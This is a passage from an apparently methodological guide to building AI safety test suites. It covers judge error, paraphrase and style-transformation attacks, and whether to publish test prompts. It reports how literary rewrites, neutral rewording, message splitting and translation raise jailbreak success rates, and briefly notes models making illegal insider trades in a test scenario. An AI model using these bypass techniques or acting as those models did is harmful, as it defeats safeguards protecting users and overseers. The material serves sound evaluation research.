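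The best way to divide the budget differed between the two benchmarks. On MMLU, adding new questions was the best use of calls until the pool of 200 ran out, and varying the instructions helped only after that. Repeating every call three times left an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the best plan's. On AILuminate, using three judges with three versions of their instructions cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, but took nine times as many calls. The full design, with five versions and eight repetitions, took 120 times as many calls as one judge with one version and reduced the error by only another 5%.

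Adding data without adding judges can make a report more misleading. Messing also studied Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and replaced the voters with models. With one judge and one set of instructions, 95% intervals from 2,000 comparisons contained the average for the whole panel only 78% of the time, because the added data had narrowed the intervals around one judge's results.

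Single judges are also easier to exploit. If a developer submitted 27 versions of a model and published only the best score, noise alone would add about 56 points to its Arena rating under a single judge and 32 under the averaged panel.

MLCommons paid Messing's salary for this work, but the result is unflattering to its benchmark, so the funding is little reason to doubt it. The small number of prompts, three per hazard category, is a better reason. The official judge has also changed since the version Messing studied. From v1.2, AILuminate uses a single evaluator that always gives the same verdict on the same response. This removes random variation, but the evaluator can still be too strict overall.

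The three-level formula can include the judge if the designer adds a term for differences in strictness and divides it by the number of judges. Suppose this term is 2% of the variance in outcomes, an illustrative figure:

| Suite of 1,000 prompts | No judge error | One judge | Three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 categories × 1 attack × 50 wordings | 64 | 28 | 45 |
| 20 categories × 50 attacks × 1 wording | 169 | 39 | 80 |
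| 100 categories × 10 attacks × 1 wording | 526 | 46 | 117 |

With one judge, no suite, however large, could give a more precise estimate than 50 independent prompts. The large advantage of 100 categories over 20 nearly disappears, because the judge is now the main source of error.

A fixed budget often has room for extra judges. In the earlier example with 10,000 units, suppose that adding two judges means each wording uses 3 units instead of 1, which is a pessimistic assumption. The best plan becomes 42 groups of 12 instead of 45 groups of 22. After accounting for judge error, it is equivalent to 66 independent prompts, compared with 37 for the original plan with one judge.

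### What more prompts can't fix

A judge equally strict with every model does little harm to a comparison, because most of the error cancels. Judges distort a comparison more when they favour different models. Anand (2026) studied this in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using 350,000 judgements in which nine judges scored answers to general requests from 0 to 5.

Anand measured reliability, the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models. Let S be the variance due to real differences, and D the variance that arises because judges favour different models. With a single judge, adding prompts removes every other source of error but leaves D untouched, so reliability can never exceed:

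S / (S + D)

With six current models as the pool of judges, this ceiling was 0.798 on the benchmark MT-Bench and between 0.829 and 0.929 on three other sets of prompts. A single judge therefore could not reach 0.8, a common standard for reliability, on MT-Bench with any number of prompts, but five judges could with 30. When Anand added a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, the ceiling for MT-Bench fell to 0.600. That there is a ceiling follows from the algebra, but its height depends on which judges a tester would consider using.

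Better scoring rules raised the ceiling more cheaply than extra judges did. On the same MT-Bench prompts, Anand compared a general scoring guide with the benchmark's own instructions, which use a scale of 1 to 10 and supply model answers for some subjects. The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. (Eight judges took part in this comparison.)

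Asking judges which of two answers is better raised the ceiling to 0.986, nearly removing it, though this test covered only 11 models. Comparing answers in pairs also introduced a bias, as a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The tester can correct for that by showing each pair in both orders.

Harm scoring differs from both methods because a safety judge usually gives a yes or no under written rules, so Anand's ceilings may be too low or too high for it. But the same problem can occur if one judge accepts a refusal that contains some risky background and another doesn't. The ranking of two models may then depend on which one tends to give such refusals. Testing thousands more paraphrases would only give a more precise measure of the chosen judge's preference.

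Anand also found that choosing prompts that separate models increases S, which adding more ordinary prompts can't do. For a safety test suite, this would mean dropping probes that every model refuses. That makes sense for comparing models, but then the designer couldn't report the attack success rate as an estimate for any wider set of attacks.

Judges, like attacks, fall into groups. In a further test with five open models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Three judges from one developer therefore count as fewer than three independent judges.

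Testing a judge only by repeating the same calls can make it look more stable than it is. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, analysed more than a million choices between pairs of answers. When they lowered the temperature of one judge, a Qwen model, from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls almost disappeared, but the part of its variation that depended on how they worded its instructions rose nearly fivefold.

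Adding more judges also can't correct a mistake that all of them make. If every judge misses the same kind of harmful answer, they will all agree and the standard error will be small. Part of the budget therefore has to go to paying people to check a random sample of the responses, including some that every judge marked as safe.

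## When rewording an attack reveals a new weakness

The budget formulas treat a paraphrase as another measurement of an attack already in the suite. That can be a mistake if the model recognises familiar wording but not the request behind it. The model might then refuse 49 wordings and answer the fiftieth, and anyone who copies the fiftieth gets the harmful answer too.

Kaur distinguishes behavioural safety, which means refusing particular wordings of a request, from structural safety, which means avoiding a harm however someone asks for it. She argues that a good score is evidence of structural safety only if it holds across equivalent wordings and new kinds of attack, and that testers should therefore report consistency next to the main score. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict standard for consistency. A safe response to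 one prompt must guarantee a safe response to every equivalent prompt, so one successful rewording shows that a model falls short.

A model that refuses everything would meet this standard, so the test also needs harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, with five paraphrases of each seed prompt, for finding requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another.

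### What plain paraphrases find

Some safeguards depend on wording. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested known jailbreaks on an updated version of GPT-3.5 with an undisclosed new safeguard. Prompts translated into Chinese and back succeeded 60% of the time, and paraphrases by a language model succeeded 69% or 71% of the time, depending on the paraphrasing instructions. A suite with only the original wordings would have made the new safeguard look better than it was.

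The effect is much smaller in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which compared wordings in 44 languages on newer models. Each harmful request had one main wording and two paraphrases per language, and each wording had about five versions with different details filled in.

| Model | Attack success rate, main wording | Attack success rate, paraphrases | Languages where paraphrases did better |
|---|---|---|---|
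| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 29 of 44 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.5% | 30 of 44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1% | 6.1% | 35 of 44 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 9.3% | 11.2% | 43 of 44 |

The paper concludes that paraphrases reach failures that the main wording misses. For Olmo, the paraphrases had the higher success rate in 4,554 combinations of request and language, compared with 2,603 for the main wording. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two paraphrases together had about ten chances to succeed and the main wording had five. When successes are rare, that difference alone could put the paraphrases ahead about twice as often. The consistency across languages is more convincing. For a designer who wanted only the average success rate, though, leaving out the paraphrases would have lowered it by at most two percentage points.

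In other experiments, paraphrasing changed almost nothing. *GitInject* (2026) tested two prompt-injection attacks on a coding agent, each hiding the instruction in a different part of a software project. All 20 paraphrases succeeded in one location and all 20 failed in the other, although the test used only one model and ran each paraphrase once. *StructBreak* (2026) ran a similar check of an attack on six models that read images as well as text. Using neutral wording in the accompanying text changed the number of successes by at most one in 20 on each model.

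Rewording can also weaken an attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) swapped synonyms into 1,440 known attack prompts to get them past a defence that looks for similar prompts in a database. Only 1.4% of the altered prompts produced a jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the originals. The paper suggests the substitutions may have removed whatever made the attacks work. But only 232 of the altered prompts got past the database, and 20 of those (8.6%) succeeded, so the overall drop doesn't isolate the effect of wording on the model.

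New questions may expose more weaknesses than paraphrases do. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), the attack success rate on GPT-4 was 41% for paraphrases and 82% for newly generated questions on related matters. On Gemma-2 27B, the rates were 36% and 82%. A related question isn't necessarily the same request, so this result supports adding attacks but doesn't show that the models were sensitive to wording.

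### Changes of style

Larger effects come from transformations. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, took harmful requests from AILuminate and had a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles. They tested 31 models from the first months of 2026 and earlier. The original requests had an attack success rate of 3.84%. The rewritten ones had a rate of 55.14%, ranging from 36.83% for the weakest style to 64.68% for the strongest. (The paper's abstract gives 55.75% as the overall rate, which can't be an average that includes the originals, since it is higher than the rate for the rewritten prompts alone.)

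Besides rewriting each attack, Galisai and colleagues placed it in a template that gave the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting the text. Because the benchmark changed the style and the task together, its results don't show how much each contributed.

It is also less certain that the rewrites kept the original request. Galisai and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep the harmful goal, but they describe no separate check that it did. Their three judges saw only the response, not the original request, and were instructed to mark uncertain cases as unsafe. A response could therefore count as a success if it contained something harmful that the original request hadn't asked for. This seems unlikely to explain a 51-point gap, since the same judges rated 96% of the responses to the original requests as safe, but it may have inflated the gap.

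The effect varied enormously between developers. The original rates here follow from subtracting the reported gaps:

| Developer | Original requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 3% | 16.7% |
| MiniMax | about 0.3% | 29.2% |
| Moonshot AI | about 1.6% | 74.1% |

Of these three, Anthropic had the highest rate on the original requests and the lowest on the rewritten ones. Small differences between the original rates could be due to chance, but they did not predict the differences on the rewritten requests.

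### Requests without alarming words

Golchin and Wetter tested whether models were reacting to alarming words. They had GPT-5.1 replace openly criminal or sensitive expressions with neutral ones while keeping the purpose and details of each request. They ran the original and revised prompts on ten models per dataset:

| Source of requests | Average attack success rate, original | Average attack success rate, revised |
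|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (207 prompts after merging duplicates) | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench (200 prompts) | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT (288 prompts) | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The revision also moved the requests into fictional or abstract settings, which makes it a transformation as well as a rewording. Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words largely drive refusals, but no test changed only the words, so the change of setting could account for much of the increase.

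Their check on meaning was better than Galisai and colleagues'. The judge compared each response with the purpose of the original request, and a revised attack counted as successful only if the response was both unsafe and usable in the real world. Three human experts reviewed 100 responses, and the judge agreed with their majority on safety 90% of the time. The 94% agreement on practical use is less impressive, because the judge labeled nearly every unsafe response practical, and a judge that always did so might have scored about as well. GPT-5.1 was both rewriter and judge, so any misunderstanding of what the original request required could have affected both steps.

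Again, the original results were a poor guide to the revised ones. On HarmBench, revising the prompts raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 89% on GPT-4o and from 36% to 80% on Grok 4. Testing only the original prompts would have wrongly suggested that Grok 4 was the more vulnerable model.

### When to count a variant as a new category

As a working rule, a transformation counts as its own category when its results across models no longer correlate with those of the original prompts. If they still correlate, the transformation adds little information about how the models compare, even if it raises or lowers the attack's success rate on every model.

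Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, supply enough data to try this. They wrote 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics, altered each in 20 ways, and tested the altered versions on eight models. Some alterations are close to plain paraphrases, such as turning an instruction into a question or adding misspellings. Others are transformations, such as translating the request or adding an argument for complying. The correlations here are not from the paper but follow from its rates:

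| Alteration | Change in the rate of harmful help, lowest to highest model (percentage points) | Correlation with original rates across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Phrased as a question | −13 to +2 | 0.98 |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 | 0.97 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 | 0.98 |
| French | −1 to +8 | 0.99 |
| Role-play | −4 to +30 | 0.99 |
| Appeal to logic | +11 to +67 | 0.26 |
| Malayalam | −58 to +55 | −0.67 |

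Under the rule, the appeal to logic and the translation into Malayalam are new categories, but the translation into French is not. "Translation" is therefore too broad a heading for deciding what to add, at least for these models, which are now old.

Role-play is by definition a different technique, but its results could be predicted almost entirely from the original ones. A designer who only wants to rank models could therefore leave it out, but it is needed for finding the worst-category rate, because it raised the rates of the two most permissive models from about two-thirds to 96% or 97%.

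Eight models are enough to establish a very strong correlation but too few to estimate a weak one precisely. If we treat the models as independent, a 95% interval for the appeal-to-logic correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. Models from the same developer may share weaknesses, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

Newer models show the same kind of divergence. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared a one-shot persuasive rewriting of each request with an automated search that adapted to the model's responses. On Claude Fable 5.1, the rewriting succeeded 7.63% of the time, within a percentage point of the search. On Claude Fable 5, the rewriting succeeded only 0.42% of the time and the search at least 5%, so one method's result would not have predicted the other's.

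### Comparing results request by request

Two versions of an attack can have similar success rates while working on different requests. Broomfield and colleagues found this when they sent the same instructions either in one message or split over several. Splitting barely changes the text, so the request almost certainly survived. Averaged over all models, the success rate was 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for split ones. But of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, only half worked both ways, while 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message.

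Some of that mismatch could be chance, since responses vary even to an identical prompt. A pilot can separate the two by including a plain paraphrase as a control. Suppose the tester takes 200 requests, writes a paraphrase and a transformed version of each, and sends all 600 prompts to one model. These results are illustrative:

| Version | Harmful responses | Same request also failed in the original version | Correlation with the original |
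|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | | |
| Plain paraphrase | 22 | 15 | 0.68 |
| Transformation | 24 | 4 | 0.08 |

The three attacks have similar success rates (10%, 11% and 12%), but the paraphrase succeeds mostly on the same requests as the original, while the transformation succeeds mostly on different ones. The transformation and the original share four successes, close to the two or three expected by chance if they were unrelated. The designer should count this transformation as a new category.

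The tester should then repeat the comparison on several models, because a transformation may matter for only one of them. Every model should receive exactly the same text, as in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026). The tester should also finish all the rewrites before seeing any results. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) used five paraphrases of each of 17 probes, all written in advance so that the wordings couldn't be tuned to the outcome. The tester should choose the correlation cut-off for a new category in advance too. No particular correlation marks the border of a category, so a designer who picks the cut-off after seeing the results can make almost any variant look new.

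A new category needs several attacks of its own, with a few wordings of each. A variant that doesn't qualify for a new category stays in the original attack's group when the tester calculates ρ and the effective sample size.

### Confirming that the request survived

A rewrite that asks for something milder can get a model to answer more often without revealing any weakness. Automatic rewriting often goes wrong, as *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) showed for ordinary language tasks. Most of the automatic methods it tested seemed to fool models often, but after people removed the bad rewrites, every method's success rate was below 11%.

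*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of excessive refusals, defines levels of rewriting that a test designer can use. At the strictest level, a rewrite changes the words but keeps exactly the same entities, events and actions. At the next level, it may drop one of them, which changes the meaning slightly. A reviewer can list the entities, events and actions in an attack and check each rewrite against the list. If a rewrite moves the request into fiction, the reviewer has to judge instead whether a full answer would still give the attacker what they originally requested.

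Software can help with the first pass. *Single Canonical Prompts* describes making paraphrases by translating each request into a distant language and back. The procedure accepts paraphrases whose text similarity to the original is between 0.30 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags those at 0.95 or above as near-copies and those at 0.30 or below as possible changes of meaning. But text similarity can't confirm that the meaning is the same, because adding "not" to a sentence hardly changes the score. A judge therefore separately compares each rewrite with its original and decides only whether the intent is the same. People should check a sample of those decisions, especially for rewrites that succeeded, because losing the original request is most misleading in those cases.

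The tester also has to check that the model understood the rewrite. Broomfield and colleagues found that models properly understood only 2.83% of instructions sent as images in Welsh or Tamil, compared with 44.82% of those sent as text. A low attack success rate on the images is therefore weak evidence of safety. In SORRY-Bench, most models responded to encoded requests with nonsense, which the judge counted as refusals, but GPT-4o, the most capable of the eight models, gave more harmful help than usual under two of the four encodings. The tester can check whether a model is able to read a given form by sending harmless requests in it. If the model can't, the tester should record the result as "not understood" and test again when the model improves.

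Finally, a change of style can mislead the judge. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how Llama Guard 3 scored harmless refusals worded in different ways. The average safety score stayed above 0.95 out of 1 for each wording, but in the worst cases rewording a refusal moved the score by more than 0.9. Prompts in an unusual style tend to get responses in an unusual style, so a judge's errors could look like a new weakness in the model. Manually reviewing some responses to both the original and transformed prompts would show whether the judge makes more mistakes on one set.

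### How many wordings it takes to find a weakness

The formula for success within k attempts also applies to a tester's search. If a share q of an attack's possible wordings succeed, the chance that at least one of m independent wordings works is:

1 − (1 − q)^m

| Share of wordings that succeed | 5 wordings | 22 wordings | 50 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% | 90% | 99.5% |
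| 30% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Testing five paraphrases will usually reveal an attack that works in a third of its wordings, but more often than not it will miss one that works in a tenth. If an attack works in only 1% of its wordings, testers need 230 paraphrases for a 90% chance of finding one that works.

The formula assumes that the wordings are independent draws, but software tends to write similar sentences. If 50 paraphrases fall into five families of ten, and all the wordings in a family succeed or fail together, they are no more useful than five independent ones. With a 10% success rate, the chance of finding the weakness falls from 99.5% to 41%. Paraphrases from several people or programs are therefore more useful than the same number from one.

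Looking for weaknesses justifies more wordings per attack than measuring an average does. Take the five suites that 10,000 units could buy in the earlier example, with a ρ of 0.3, and suppose the average success rate is 5%. If success rates vary between attacks according to the beta-binomial model, the suites would find these numbers of attacks that work in at least one wording (all figures are illustrative):

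| Suite | Working attacks found, on average |
|---|---|
| 49 attacks, 1 wording each | 2.5 |
| 48 attacks, 5 wordings each | 6.9 |
| 45 attacks, 22 wordings each | 11.7 |
| 40 attacks, 50 wordings each | 13.0 |
| 25 attacks, 200 wordings each | 10.6 |

The plan with 22 wordings still gives the most precise average, but the plan with 50 finds slightly more weaknesses. The illustrative suite's 50 wordings are therefore a reasonable choice for a developer looking for things to fix, though with only 20 attacks the suite would find between six and seven weaknesses.

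Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful, independently each time, then 50 wordings of an attack that never works have a 39% chance of producing at least one apparent success. When only one wording in 50 appears to succeed, somebody should read the response and send that wording again before adding a weakness to the list.

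## Deciding which test prompts to publish

The designer also has to decide who may see the prompts. Publication can spoil a prompt as a test in three ways: developers may tune their models to refuse it, it may enter training data by accident, and attackers may learn what the suite leaves out. Researchers have documented tuning and accidental exposure for benchmarks in general, but the evidence from safety tests is thin and hard to interpret. The claim that attackers may learn from a suite's gaps rests mainly on argument.

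### Tuning to published prompts

Developers have a reason to train on any test that buyers look at. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, cite allegations that some developers deliberately trained on test questions to improve their rankings. They also cite studies in which training on reworded or translated test questions raised scores, so a developer can tune to a benchmark without using its exact text.

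Tuning a model on published test prompts can be legitimate. MLCommons offers AILuminate's practice prompts partly so that developers can improve their models, and a model that learns to refuse those prompts is safer against them. But its failure rate on those prompts will understate how often it would fail on others.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared published and new prompts. The study tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests to a chatbot and flag the harmful ones, on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. These are the results for four of the models:

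| Guardrail model | Accuracy, published prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful published prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The study does not report the last two columns, which are estimated from its totals. They matter because about 500 of the published prompts are harmless and should be let through, compared with only ten of the new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much higher on the published set. This explains Llama Guard's apparent drop of 26 points, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop remains when only harmful prompts are counted.

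Memorisation is only one possible reason for that drop, because the new prompts also differed in style. Many of the published prompts are openly criminal, whereas Young gave the new ones a plausible professional setting and chose styles likely to succeed. One printed example is a question that an honest supplier might also ask. A guardrail that relied on alarming words would have done badly on the new set even if it had not been trained on any published prompt. Golchin and Wetter's neutral rewrites had an effect of similar size on chatbots. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. The small number of new prompts gives a margin of error of about eight points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result.

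*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for a small detector called protectai-v2. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts. The paper attributes the drop to attacks published after the detector's release. But in *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested what appears to be the same detector, which caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. The 200 unseen prompts come from JailbreakBench's collection of plain requests, so the detector may have scored zero because its developers built it for a different kind of attack.

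Developers can also tune a model to a jailbreak technique instead of a specific prompt. In the first full version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2026, three of the eight models tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives several possible reasons, including genuine robustness and errors by the judge. Another is that a model may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. A tester can check for this by putting harmless requests in the same form. If the model refuses those too, the low attack success rate shows that it recognises the form, and a new technique may still work.

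### Accidental exposure in training data

Developers collect training text from the web, where published prompts appear in papers, code repositories and discussions. *Gate AI* (2026) claims that popular public sets of prompt injections "almost certainly" appear in the training data of modern models, but offers no measurement. The claim is plausible because, as Wu and colleagues note, researchers have repeatedly found test data from other kinds of benchmarks in training sets.

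Accidental exposure to test prompts doesn't necessarily improve a model's safety score. A developer who tunes a model on the prompts shows it that the right response to each one is a refusal, but a web page may contain a prompt with no response, or with the harmful response that led someone to write about it.

*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a January 2026 study, found that some models failed most often on the published wording of a scenario. The scenario, which other researchers published in November 2023, tempts a model to trade on inside information. The study ran 200 rewordings of different lengths, each 100 times per model. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but almost never with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published wording and rarely with much shorter or longer versions.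 Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade.

Tuning to the scenario would have made failures less frequent near the published wording, but they were more frequent there. The study suggests that exposure in training caused this, which could happen if a model had read accounts of other models making the trade. But Claude Haiku 3 also failed more often near the published wording, and its training data should predate the scenario. Qwen 3 failed about as often on rewordings of similar length, so memory of the exact text can't be the whole explanation either.

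A simpler possibility is that the scenario's designers kept a wording because it made a model misbehave, in which case most changes would make it less effective. Much shorter versions may also put less pressure on the model. The study used only one scenario, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. It does show that a gap between published and unpublished wordings can go in either direction, so testers should look for both.

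The scenario's designers had tried to prevent exposure by adding a canary string to their data, a unique marker that lets developers find a file and remove it from training text. This works only if developers search for the string, and it doesn't protect prompts copied without the marker.

### What publication tells attackers

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for keeping jailbreak prompts from attackers. Ready-made prompts and templates reduce the skill and time an attack takes, and detailed results show which models are most vulnerable and which techniques work best. They argue the danger is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't repair every copy. They don't measure how much publication would help an attacker. Their benchmark contains only known techniques, taken from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so publishing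 it would mostly save attackers the work of collecting and testing them.

The more attacks a suite covers, the more a published list helps attackers find untested ones, although fewer remain. Suppose a suite covers 20 of the 240 combinations of topic, technique, language and turn mode in the earlier example. An attacker who picks a combination at random already has a 92% chance of finding an untested one. If the suite covers 216 combinations, that chance is only 10%, and the published list raises it to 100%.

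An untested combination isn't necessarily weak, and attackers can find weaknesses by trying the model. Failed attempts have little consequence for attackers with their own copy of the model, so the list doesn't help them much. It would help more on a hosted service that suspends users after repeated refusals. No experiment described here compares attackers who have seen a test suite with attackers who haven't, although one would be easy to run with two groups of paid testers.

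MLCommons compromises by disclosing only part of its jailbreak benchmark's coverage. It publishes a taxonomy of 17 attack mechanisms in eight categories and says that it used 12 attacks, with at least one from every category. Since each attack belongs to a single mechanism, readers can work out that at least five mechanisms went untested, but they can't tell which ones.

### The case for openness

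Much of the criticism in the earlier sections was possible only because researchers could read the prompts. Golchin and Wetter found the near-duplicates in AdvBench by comparing its published requests with one another, and Messing studied AILuminate's judges with its open demonstration prompts. Outsiders can't look for the same faults in a hidden set.

Publishing test prompts also lets other researchers repeat a result. Maple and colleagues note that JailbreakBench requires researchers to publish the attacks they submit. But Young withheld detailed templates for the new prompts to prevent misuse, which makes it harder for others to check whether a guardrail should have blocked every prompt he labelled harmful.

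Hidden tests require trust in the people who run them. Wu and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hidden maths problems. Its creator, Epoch AI, did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development until after OpenAI had announced its results on it. Epoch later had to update the problems because an internal review found errors in some of them.

Giving approved reviewers access to hidden material solves part of this problem. MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses and scoring records of its jailbreak benchmark for authorised auditors and researchers. One of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks, which is useful but less independent than a review by a critic with no ties to MLCommons.

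A designer can also publish much about a test suite without publishing the prompts. Maple and colleagues disclose the scoring rules, the stages of the judging process and the judge's measured error rates. They withhold the judge's instructions and component models, because a developer could use them to tune responses to score well. They also withhold each tested model's results by hazard category, partly because they can't yet give honest margins of error. The benchmark has only 24 original requests per hazard, which it transforms repeatedly, and its judge makes more errors than they consider acceptable.

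They treat each release as irreversible and judge it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. This rule is sensible for weapons prompts. For most other topics, the benefits of outside scrutiny seem to outweigh the expected harm from publication, at least for part of the suite.

### Partly hidden and renewable sets

AILuminate's designers split a single pool of prompts into a public set and a hidden set. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a similar division for FORTRESS, a benchmark covering weapons, political violence and financial crime. The benchmark has just over 1,010 adversarial prompts, and Scale AI published 500 of them. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) propose replacing test prompts regularly instead.

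| Approach | Available to developers | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12,000 practice prompts | 12,000 hidden prompts for official scores | Hidden prompts may closely resemble public ones |
| FORTRESS | 500 prompts | Roughly 500 hidden prompts | One score combines both parts |
| Jailbreak Distillation | Each edition, if its designer publishes it | New prompts for the next edition | A simple rerun keeps the same goals and attack methods |

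MLCommons allows only results from AILuminate's official test to carry its name, but some of that test's prompts may be public. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the benchmark's demonstration test, whose 1,200 prompts have an open licence, is a 10% random sample of the official test. If that is literally true, a tenth of the official prompts are public, though the description may just be loosely worded.

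AILuminate's official judge is also more exposed than its prompts, because developers can use it in an online practice test before the official one. They can't see how it works, but they can change their model and check which responses pass. Fitting a model to the judge's mistakes could therefore raise its official score, even if nobody has seen the hidden prompts.

The FORTRESS leaderboard draws on both parts but reports a single risk score for each model. Publishing a separate score for each part would require no extra testing and would help readers spot models that do better on the public prompts.

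To build their test set, Zhang and colleagues took 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, used existing attack methods to turn each goal into many prompts, and selected the prompts that worked best against four small open models. Every model under test receives the same prompts. To produce a new edition, the designer reruns the software with different random choices, new attack methods or new models.

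Ranking prompts purely by success produced a set that worked 81.8% of the time on average across the models under test, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool. But that set covered only 77.5% of the harmful goals and clearly separated fewer pairs of models than the random selection did (71.1% against 86.7%). Choosing one successful prompt per goal in turn covered every goal, and those prompts worked 73.3% of the time. None of these rates estimates how often ordinary attacks succeed, because the software picked prompts that had already succeeded elsewhere.

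Rerunning the software with different random choices mainly protects against memorised text. Because HarmBench's goals and attack methods are public, a developer could produce thousands of similar prompts and train on them before the next edition appeared. The designer has to add new goals and methods to test anything the developer couldn't have prepared for.

### Why whole categories must stay hidden

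Suppose the designer of the illustrative suite publishes 25 wordings of each of its 20 attacks and hides the other 25. This keeps half the prompts secret but reveals every attack. A developer who trains a model to refuse the public wordings will probably improve its results on the hidden ones too, because wordings of the same attack tend to succeed and fail together. To test the model on attacks the developer hasn't seen, the designer needs held-out categories, which stay entirely out of published and training material.

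Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much difference this can make. Fomin trained simple detectors to recognise attacks from a language model's internal activations, using 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, the main detector had a 99.6% chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless prompt. When Fomin held out one collection at a time, the figure fell to 91.2%.

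Fomin then held out every collection in a category at once. The table gives the share of prompts that the detector classified correctly:

| Category | One collection held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 62.3% | 61.6% |

The plain harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, which produce similar activations. Training on one therefore helped the detector with the other, and holding out both removed that benefit. The jailbreak collections apparently had so little in common that holding out a second one hardly mattered. Keeping a category of test prompts private is useful only if no similar prompts are public under another name.

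A prompt's source can also make it recognizable. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which collection a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Prompts from the same supplier may be similar in length, format and phrasing, so a designer with several suppliers could reserve one for the hidden set.

These results are for attack detectors, and a chatbot's refusals may carry over to new categories better or worse than detectors do. Fomin also warns that testing on held-out collections doesn't measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

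A category can be hidden from one suite and still be well known. Role-play, for example, can't be a true held-out category, because research papers are full of role-play attacks and developers train against them. To test a model on an unfamiliar category, the designer needs some attacks that have never appeared in public, and these take a lot of work to devise. Hidden examples of familiar techniques are still worth having, but they measure how well the model handles new cases of a known problem.

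The designer should choose the held-out categories at random before seeing any results. Otherwise the held-out set might contain mostly strange attacks, or mostly attacks that already work, and its failure rate would not be comparable with the public set's.

### A check with matched sets

The designer can check whether publication has affected the scores by comparing results on a public set and a hidden set of equal difficulty. Suppose the designer writes 100 attacks with ten wordings each. The designer pairs the attacks by topic and technique, then randomly assigns one from each pair to the public set and the other to the hidden set, keeping all the wordings of an attack together. Each set then has 50 attacks and 500 prompts.

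A year after publication, a new model gives 10 harmful responses on the public set (2%) and 30 on the hidden set (6%). If the prompts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.06 × 0.94/500) ≈ 1.23 percentage points

The difference is 4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.4 (4 ± 1.96 × 1.23). This looks like good evidence that the public score is too favourable.

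But the prompts come in groups of ten. If the intra-group correlation is a third, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4, which doubles the standard error. The interval then runs from about −0.8 to 8.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If each set of 500 prompts instead had 250 attacks in two wordings each, the design effect would be 1.33 and the interval would run from about 1.2 to 6.8. A designer who plans to run this check therefore needs many attacks and few wordings of each.

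The original suite of 20 attacks is far too small for this purpose. If the designer published ten of its categories and hid the other ten, a 4-point difference between the two halves would have an interval of roughly −6 to 14, assuming the same correlation of 0.3 as before.

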